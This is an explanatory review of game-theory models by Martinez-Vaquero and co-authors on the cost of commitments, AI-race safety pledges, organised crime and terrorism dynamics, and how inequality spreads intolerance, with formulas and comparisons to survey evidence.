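They compared two ways of paying for a commitment. In the first, the proposer pays *E* only after the other player accepts, like someone who checks that a partner is willing before hiring a lawyer. In the second, the proposer pays *E* in advance and loses it if the other player refuses. Negotiations often work this way, because people spend time and effort before they know whether the other side will agree.

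In one-shot games, the most common mixed state consisted of honest proposers and honest acceptors, both of whom defect when there is no agreement. With payment after acceptance, they earn:

| | Proposer earns | Acceptor earns |
|---|---:|---:|
| Meeting a proposer | *b* − *c* − *E*/2 | *b* − *c* |
| Meeting an acceptor | *b* − *c* − *E* | 0 |

Two acceptors earn nothing because neither makes an offer. This is why acceptors can't take over completely. Let *x* be the share of proposers. The mixture settles when both types earn the same on average:

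*x*(*b* − *c* − *E*/2) + (1 − *x*)(*b* − *c* − *E*) = *x*(*b* − *c*).

Solving for *x* gives

*x* = 1 − (*E*/2)/(*b* − *c* − *E*/2).

With payment in advance, the paper's formula implies that two proposers who meet each pay the full *E*. A proposer then earns *b* − *c* − *E* from everyone in the mixture, an acceptor still earns *x*(*b* − *c*) on average, and

*x* = 1 − *E*/(*b* − *c*).

If *b* − *c* is 3 and *E* is 0.25, proposers make up about 96 per cent of the population in the first case and 92 per cent in the second. Acceptors do little direct harm at these levels because they fail to cooperate only when they meet each other, which happens in fewer than 1 per cent of encounters.

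When the authors removed acceptors from the model, honest proposers took over the whole population if payment came after acceptance, so acceptors had only been reducing cooperation slightly under that scheme. Pure defectors took over if payment came in advance.

A proposer that pays in advance loses *E* every time it meets someone who refuses. In a population made up only of proposers and pure defectors, proposers do better than defectors only if their share exceeds *E*/(*b* − *c*), which is one twelfth in the example. A few proposers therefore can't spread, so a population that falls into defection stays there.

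Acceptors let the population escape defection. Among defectors they receive no offers, so they defect and earn nothing, like everyone else. Their numbers can therefore grow by chance. Once they exceed a twelfth of the population, a single proposer meets enough of them to earn more than the defectors do. Proposers then spread, and the population moves to the mixed state, which defectors can't invade.

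### Why acceptors do harm in longer games

The 2017 paper also studied repeated games with an average of ten rounds and found no mixed states there, probably because the set-up cost is small compared with the gains from a whole game. With the same illustrative numbers and no errors, the formulas predict a mixture with only four to eight acceptors in the simulated population of 1,000, few enough to disappear by chance.

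Proposers also no longer need help from acceptors. Even if they pay in advance, they can spread among defectors once they make up about one in 120 people, instead of one in 12. Removing acceptors from the repeated game increased cooperation in most cases. The exception was when proposers paid in advance and errors were frequent. Without acceptors, the population was then equally likely to end up with only honest proposers or only defectors.

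Acceptors do harm partly by taking the place of proposers. If they take over completely, nobody offers a commitment and everyone defects. Acceptors then earn no more than pure defectors, who can replace them by chance. In the study, acceptors made pure defectors more successful even when acceptors were uncommon.

This gets worse when apologising carries only a small penalty. In the 2015 paper, both proposers and acceptors exploited such apologies. When the 2017 model allowed mixed states, the cheats who took over were acceptors who defected and apologised every time. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues conclude that a commitment system should admit acceptors only if agreements are short-term and people can't find out in advance who is willing to take part.

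### Agreements in groups

Making everyone share the set-up cost would remove the acceptors' advantage. In the 2013 model, proposers who insisted on this could bear a cost of up to 2(*b* − *c*), three times the earlier limit. *Centralized versus Personalized Commitments and Their Influence on Cooperation in Group Interactions*, a paper for the 2017 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, extended this idea to groups. It compared commitments that players arrange themselves with commitments that a central body arranges. Martinez-Vaquero is the third of its four authors, who include Han and Pereira.

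In the main example, five players can each put 1 into a common pot. The pot triples and all five share it equally, so each contribution returns 0.6 to the person who made it. A commitment costs 0.5 to arrange and takes effect only if at least four players sign.

When players made their own arrangements, proposers dominated the population 42 per cent of the time and one of three defecting types did so 45 per cent of the time. For the rest, the dominant type was unconditional cooperators, who sign and contribute but never propose. They make cooperation unstable because they avoid the set-up cost and so do better than proposers, but defectors then exploit them. Proposers later displace the defectors, and the cycle starts again.

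With a central body, nobody had to propose an agreement, and everyone who signed paid an equal share of the cost. Players who signed and contributed made up 97 per cent of the long-run population, and 100 per cent if all five players had to sign. But if one or two signatures were enough, defection was the most common outcome, and the central scheme did worse than private arrangements.

Requiring more signatures also lets agreements work at higher set-up costs. According to the paper's conditions, honest signers can resist every rival when the set-up cost is at most about 2.2 contributions if four players must sign, or 10 if all five must. These results assume a central body that is honest, costs nothing extra to run and always collects its fines. Policing and other duties could add costs, according to the paper.

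### The AI-race models

Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts later modelled a race to develop AI. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) describes two teams competing for a large prize. Unsafe work is cheaper and faster but could cause a disaster in which the team loses everything. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work and the risk of disaster is between 33 and 78 per cent, unsafe work spreads even though this is against the collective interest.

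*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) added safety pledges to a model of AI development. It kept the advance agreement, the freedom to refuse it and a penalty for breaking it, but violators lose speed instead of paying compensation. Pledges with sanctions reduced unsafe work where it was harmful. At lower risks, where speed is better in the model, they avoided the over-regulation that results from punishing all unsafe work. Some pledge-breakers survived when punishment was inefficient.

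The group has since studied the AI race in an experiment with people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, found no significant difference in unsafe choices between maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent. Exploratory analysis linked unsafe choices to falling behind and to rivals' unsafe moves. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the race and found no common strategy. Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, found that rewards support commitments between firms better than punishments do. Martinez-Vaquero is not an author of any of these papers.

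## Rome and Madrid: organised crime, inequality and intolerance

In the Madrid and Brussels models, the worst a player can do is withhold help or break a promise. In the crime model that Martinez-Vaquero built in Rome with Valerio Dolci and Vito Trianni, players can also gain by harming others.

### A simple model from a large project

The model came out of PROTON, a European Union project on how criminal organisations and terrorist networks recruit. The project ran from 2016 to 2019, according to ICONS's *PROTON*. Its main product was PROTON-S, which simulates 5,000 to 40,000 people with family and other ties. Policy makers can use it to test measures such as a new community centre or harsher policing before introducing them, according to CORDIS's *Society simulation tool enables informed counter-terrorist policies*.

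By contrast, Martinez-Vaquero, Dolci and Trianni built a very small model. In *Unravelling the dynamics of organised crime and terrorist networks*, a post about their paper, they explain that they left out the details of particular cases so that the model could cover both organised crime and terrorism.

Each player is an honest citizen, a member of a criminal organisation or a lone offender (a "lone wolf" in the paper). In the main runs, players meet in random groups of 10 drawn from a population of 50.

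Each round begins with an acting stage, in which one random person in the group can act. An honest citizen does nothing. A lone offender harms all nine other people in the group, including other offenders, and keeps the proceeds. A member of the organisation harms only non-members and splits the proceeds with the other members in the group. In the main runs, each victim loses 1 and the offender gains 1 per victim. A lone offender therefore makes 9 from a crime, while an organisation with three members in the group makes 7, or about 2.3 for each member.

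In the investigation stage that follows, someone checks a random person in the group. There are three kinds of punishment:

| Who punishes | Whom | What the expected punishment depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Any offender | A fixed level |
| Honest citizens | Any offender | Their share of the group |
| The organisation | Lone offenders only | Its share of the group |

A check catches a lone offender one time in ten. Members of the organisation are easier to catch because they can be punished for each other's crimes. If any member commits a crime and the check finds a member, that person receives the full punishment and the other members in the group receive half each. With three members in a group of ten, each member's expected state punishment per round is six times that of a lone offender.

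People then copy the roles that earn more, as in the replicator equation. In simulations, the average paths over 500 runs of 50,000 steps each closely followed the calculated ones, except that the centre of one spiral was in a slightly different place.

### How much punishment stops a lone offender

The authors derived a simple threshold for a population without an organisation, assuming that the group is the whole population. Here *N* is the size of the group, *c* is the harm to each victim and *β* is the combined punishment from the state and citizens.

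A lone offender acts in one round out of *N* and then takes *c* from each of *N* − 1 people, an average of *c*(*N* − 1)/*N* per round. An offender is also never the victim of their own crimes, which saves another *c*/*N* compared with an honest person. Together these come to exactly *c*. Against this, the offender has to commit the crime and then be the one person checked, which happens in one round out of *N*². Honest people therefore earn more when

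*β*/*N*² > *c*, or *β*/*c* > *N*².

For groups of 10, the punishment must be more than 100 times the harm to one victim. Doubling the size of the group quadruples the punishment needed, because there are more people to rob and to hide among. With the same payoffs, the threshold is about 92 when groups of 10 come from a population of 50, as in the main runs.

### When a stronger state makes things worse

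When citizens do not punish anyone, the outcome depends on punishment by the organisation and the state. If the organisation punishes lone offenders only lightly, lone offenders take over the population unless state punishment is either very weak or strong enough to end crime. If the organisation punishes them heavily and the state is weak, the organisation and honest citizens coexist. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues connect this with theories in criminology that organised crime offers protection where the state does not.

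The paper's payoff formulas give a rough measure of this protection. In a very large population where the organisation's punishment is 400 and the state's is 10, the organisation settles at about 28 per cent of the population, and an honest citizen loses about 0.26 per round to it. A single honest citizen surrounded by lone offenders would lose 0.9.

If the state raises its punishment to 20, the organisation shrinks to about 15 per cent. It is now too small to deter lone offenders, who earn more than everyone else and start to spread. In the authors' results they take over the entire population, and crime disappears only when state punishment is far higher, at around 100. (The paper's text gives 200 as an example of a takeover. This is above the level that ends crime, so it is probably a misprint for 20.)

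This result depends on the assumption that organisations are easier to catch than individuals, which the authors acknowledge is a simplification. They found that the organisation dominates under a wider range of conditions when members share less of one another's punishment. Real organisations can also bribe or intimidate the people who investigate them, which would favour them further. The model shows that a crackdown could backfire in this way, but it doesn't show that one usually would.

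Punishment by citizens works differently because it weakens as honest people become rarer. When honest people are numerous, they catch members of the organisation first. The organisation shrinks, lone offenders multiply, and the number of honest people falls. With fewer citizens to punish it, the organisation recovers and drives down the number of lone offenders. In the paper's main examples, these cycles eventually end. Without state punishment, they slowly widen until organised crime dominates. With a weak state, they tend to narrow towards a stable mixture of many lone offenders, a few honest citizens and a few members of the organisation.

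### Terrorism and propaganda

To model terrorism, the authors treat the organisation as a terrorist network and the lone offenders as lone attackers. Both want the same thing, so the network no longer punishes lone attackers. In this version, the network can also receive part of the benefit from a lone attack, such as prestige, and its propaganda can affect how often lone attackers strike.

Without either link, the network survives only when punishment is very low. According to the paper's results, propaganda alone does not make the network dominant. Its conclusions describe propaganda as "central" to a stable balance between the network and lone attackers, and as more important than the transfer of benefits. These claims are compatible because a network can survive without dominating. The authors' post goes further, calling propaganda "largely the most important mechanism that promotes terror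 in a society".

The model does not support that wording well. A lone attacker who gets the chance to act does so with probability

1 − *δ*(1 − *p*),

where *δ* is the strength of propaganda and *p* is the network's share of the group. Without propaganda, *δ* is 0 and lone attackers always strike. When *δ* is 0.5, they strike half the time if no network members are present and more often as the network grows, but never more often than they would without propaganda. The formula represents attackers who hold back when the network is small. It can show how a small network survives alongside lone attackers, but it can't show that propaganda causes attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

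### What the crime model leaves out

Offenders in the model never retaliate against those who punish them, although other studies of crime have found retaliation important. The model also includes only one criminal organisation, whereas real ones compete and sometimes work together. Everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, so friends and relatives play no special part in recruitment. The authors suggest testing the model on cases where an established mafia opens branches in new territory, which would require better data on how such branches spread.

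Later work by others has added social networks. van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2024), in *Criminal organizations exhibit hysteresis, resilience, and robustness by balancing security and efficiency*, modelled organisations that need several roles, such as production, distribution and management. A crime pays only if people in all the roles take part, and people look for partners among their own contacts. The costs that organisations could survive were higher when people had more contacts and lower when people mostly knew others in the same role.

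Punishment strong enough to prevent a criminal organisation from forming could still fail to break up an existing one. In an example where everyone could reach everyone else, an established organisation collapsed only when the cost of crime rose to about 56 per cent of its benefit. After the collapse, the cost could fall well below that level before the organisation came back.

### How intolerance enters the reputation model

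Martinez-Vaquero's 2023 paper on inequality returns to the reputation model from Madrid. Its direct source is an earlier extension of that model by Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta (2014), in *Spreading of intolerance under economic stress*. They divided the population into two groups that everyone can tell apart, for example by religion or skin colour. Tolerant people ignore the difference. Intolerant people follow the same rules as everyone else, with four exceptions:

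- They never help anyone from the other group.
- They judge everyone from the other group to be bad, whatever that person does.
- They judge members of their own group to be good if they refuse to help the other group.
- They judge members of their own group to be bad if they help the other group.

The last two rules put pressure on people who would otherwise be tolerant.

Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta reinterpreted the original model's accidental failures to help as cases where economic stress leaves people unable to afford to help. Observers see that someone didn't help but don't know whether that person was poor or unwilling.

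They found that, under six of the leading eight strategies, intolerance can invade a tolerant population when help often fails or is worth little compared with its cost, and that minorities are most at risk. The other two strategies, which let a person with a bad reputation regain a good one only by helping someone with a good reputation, always kept intolerance out. The researchers therefore predict that societies with stricter morals will resist intolerance better.

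They also tested subsidies for helping the other group. Even when this help cost nothing, a fully intolerant population could become fully tolerant only if both groups received the subsidy. Intolerance could return as soon as the subsidy ended.

### Adding inequality

In the 2014 model both groups are equally poor. Martinez-Vaquero let them differ in the 2023 paper. Let *y* be the share of people in group A, *ε*(A) and *ε*(B) the fractions of intended help that fail in each group, and *ε* the average over the whole population. A group's income is proportional to its size and to the fraction of its help that succeeds. The Gini coefficient, the standard measure of inequality, is then the richer group's share of income minus its share of the population. With A as the reference group, it is

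*G* = *y*(1 − *y*)[*ε*(B) − *ε*(A)]/(1 − *ε*).

*G* is positive when A is richer and negative when B is. Suppose that the groups are equal in size and that 20 per cent of A's help and 40 per cent of B's help fails. The average failure rate is 30 per cent, and *G* is 0.25 × 0.2/0.7, or about 0.07. Group A then has half the population and about 57 per cent of the income.

Holding average stress constant while changing *G* separates the effect of inequality from that of poverty. Martinez-Vaquero found that when the benefit of help was twice its cost, populations that could keep intolerance out when equal generally became vulnerable to it as inequality grew. Poor minorities were again at high risk. Inequality that favoured a vulnerable group could protect it, but risked letting intolerance into the other group.

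Once one group had become intolerant, the other could almost always become intolerant too, especially if the first group was the majority. Under the six vulnerable strategies, no change in wealth could then restore tolerance. Relations could get worse even without more people becoming intolerant. When a rich minority turned intolerant, the poorer majority helped it less by applying its usual rules about reputation.

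Both papers test only whether an invasion can begin, not how many people end up intolerant.

### Why a poor minority may favour the rich

In the model, a poor, tolerant minority can be more willing to help rich people who discriminate against it than to help its own members. In the paper's example, the rich group makes up 70 per cent of the population and is intolerant, *G* is 0.3, and 30 per cent of all attempts to help fail. Under one of the stricter vulnerable strategies, members of the minority intend to help the rich about three times as often as they intend to help each other.

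This strategy reserves help for people with good reputations. The poor lose theirs because observers think less of them whenever they fail to help someone in good standing. The rich improve their reputations by helping one another, and they lose little by refusing to help the poor, since most of the poor have bad reputations and the strategy allows people to refuse them help. In the model's solution for this case, the minority sees about 91 per cent of the rich as good, but only about 28 per cent of its own members.

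The example is extreme because, under the Gini formula, these numbers mean that the rich group's help always succeeds and the poor group's always fails. The result therefore shows only whom the poor would like to help. At lower levels of inequality, the minority is more willing to help its own members.

A more lenient strategy, in which people with bad reputations help others with bad reputations, removes the bias. In the same example, everyone in the minority ends up with a bad reputation, so they intend to help everybody. The drawback is that people who deserve their bad reputations also get help.

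### When redistribution works

Martinez-Vaquero modelled redistribution as a change in the two groups' stress that leaves the average the same. The outcome depends on the starting point:

- In some populations, redistribution can prevent intolerance and can also reverse it after one group has become intolerant. Reversing it may take two steps, first making the intolerant group richer than the other until tolerance returns, and then moving towards equality.
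- In others, it works only as prevention. Once one group is intolerant, the other is likely to follow.
- In the rest, typically where average stress is too high, no division of the same wealth keeps intolerance out.

Martinez-Vaquero concludes that redistribution should increase equality and come before intolerance appears. He describes these results as a best case because redistribution costs nothing in the model. People in the model also can't move between groups.

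### Comparison with survey evidence

Several studies have found the overall pattern the model predicts. In *Economic Inequality and Intolerance*, Andersen and Fetner (2008) found that tolerance of homosexuality tends to be lower where national income inequality is higher, based on data from 35 democracies. In *Why rising inequality drives anti-immigrant voting in America*, Polacko describes a study of surveys from nine US presidential elections between 1988 and 2020. Attitudes to immigration were about eight percentage points more restrictive at the highest levels of state inequality than at the lowest. The difference was about eight points among people who expected their finances to get worse and three among those who were more optimistic.

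Other results are less favourable. In *Income Inequality and Self-Reported Values*, Corneo and Neher (2012) examined six kinds of values, including tolerance, in 34 countries over almost 30 years, and in most cases found no robust effect of inequality. Nilsson reports that people in up to 56 countries were more willing to have Jews or Muslims as neighbours when national uncertainty was higher. A simple link between hard times and intolerance would suggest the opposite, though uncertainty isn't the same as poverty.

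Even the favourable studies test the model only loosely. They mostly measure how the general population feels about minorities such as immigrants or gay people, whereas intolerance in the model starts most easily inside a minority. None of them tests whether people become intolerant because poverty damages reputations.

*Macro-Economic Inequality and National Stereotypes in 45 Non-Western Countries* (2025) offers a partial parallel to the minority that favours the rich. People rated richer nations as more competent but less warm than their own. The poorer their own country was, the more they favoured others on competence and themselves on warmth. These are stereotypes, though, and someone who thinks a richer group is competent may still prefer to help their own.

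Redistribution may also be harder to introduce than in the model, where wealth can move to whichever group needs it. Magni (2020) found that inequality increases support only for redistribution that benefits native-born citizens. If voters agree to help only their own group, redistribution could leave out the people whose poverty puts tolerance at risk.
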